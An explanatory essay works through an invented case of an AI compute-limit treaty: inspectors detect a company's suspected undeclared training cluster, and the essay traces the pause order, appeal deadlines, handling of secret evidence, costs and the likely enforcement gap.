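Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model without a licence. A company has no licence but has declared a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips, which should take about 18 days. At the end of day 16, inspectors notice heavy traffic between this cluster and another with 40,000 chips. The company had declared the second cluster for serving customers. (The company, figures and deadlines are invented.)

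If the extra chips have been helping from the start, the two clusters together average 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The run has then used

16 days × 86,400 seconds × 7 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and will cross the limit in about 13 hours. The treaty sets these deadlines, counted from the inspectors' report:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must have | If they miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
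| 2 hours | The chief inspector and a duty commissioner from another country order a pause | Reasonable suspicion, from records that a second inspector has checked | The run continues |
| 3 hours | The company saves its work and pauses | The order | Its government has the chips switched off |
| 24 hours | The inspectorate sends the company its reasons | A summary specific enough to answer | The order lapses |
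| 72 hours | Three judges decide whether to keep the pause | Strong evidence, and the company's reply | The order lapses |
| 30 days | The same judges give a final ruling | Proof that a breach is more likely than not | The order lapses |
| 60 days | A council of governments votes on a penalty | The judges' ruling | Each government must publish its reasons |

The order covers as little as possible. The company must pause the training run and cut the link between the clusters, but it can keep serving customers. Because it has saved its work, it can resume from the same point. If a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 72 hours costs $14.4 million. Even if the inspectors think there is only a 20% chance that they are right, the pause is worth its cost as long as an unlicensed run would do at least $72 million of expected harm.

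The company appeals at once. It says the second cluster was only testing the unfinished model, which would not count towards the limit. The inspectorate has the traffic records and a tip from a foreign intelligence agency, and wants to keep the tip secret. The judges apply the rules from the 2013 Kadi ruling. They read the tip themselves and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, the company gets a summary, and the judges give the tip less weight because the company can't answer it fully. If it isn't, and the inspectorate still refuses to disclose the tip, the judges ignore it. In December 2025, the World Bank Group issued its own rules on withholding evidence from accused parties in cases involving its investment insurer, according to the World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026).

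At 72 hours the judges vote two to one to keep the pause in place, because the traffic was too heavy for ordinary testing. If the company asks for more time to prepare, the pause continues, so the company can't end it by delaying. The judges then appoint an expert to examine the logs and rerun part of the training inside the company's building, so that the weights never leave it.

If the expert finds that the company was telling the truth, the judges lift the order and award compensation. Thirty days of idle chips would cost $144 million, a large sum for an agency with a budget like the IAEA's, so the member governments would have to guarantee the payment. If the second cluster was training the model, the pause stays in force until the company gets a licence or deletes the model, and the council votes on a penalty by double majority.

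The process is most likely to fail in the third hour, when the company's government must enforce the order. If the company were American and the US government refused to act, the run would cross the limit about ten hours later, before the judges had received the company's reply. The treaty should therefore require every member to make such orders binding in its own law before the first inspection.
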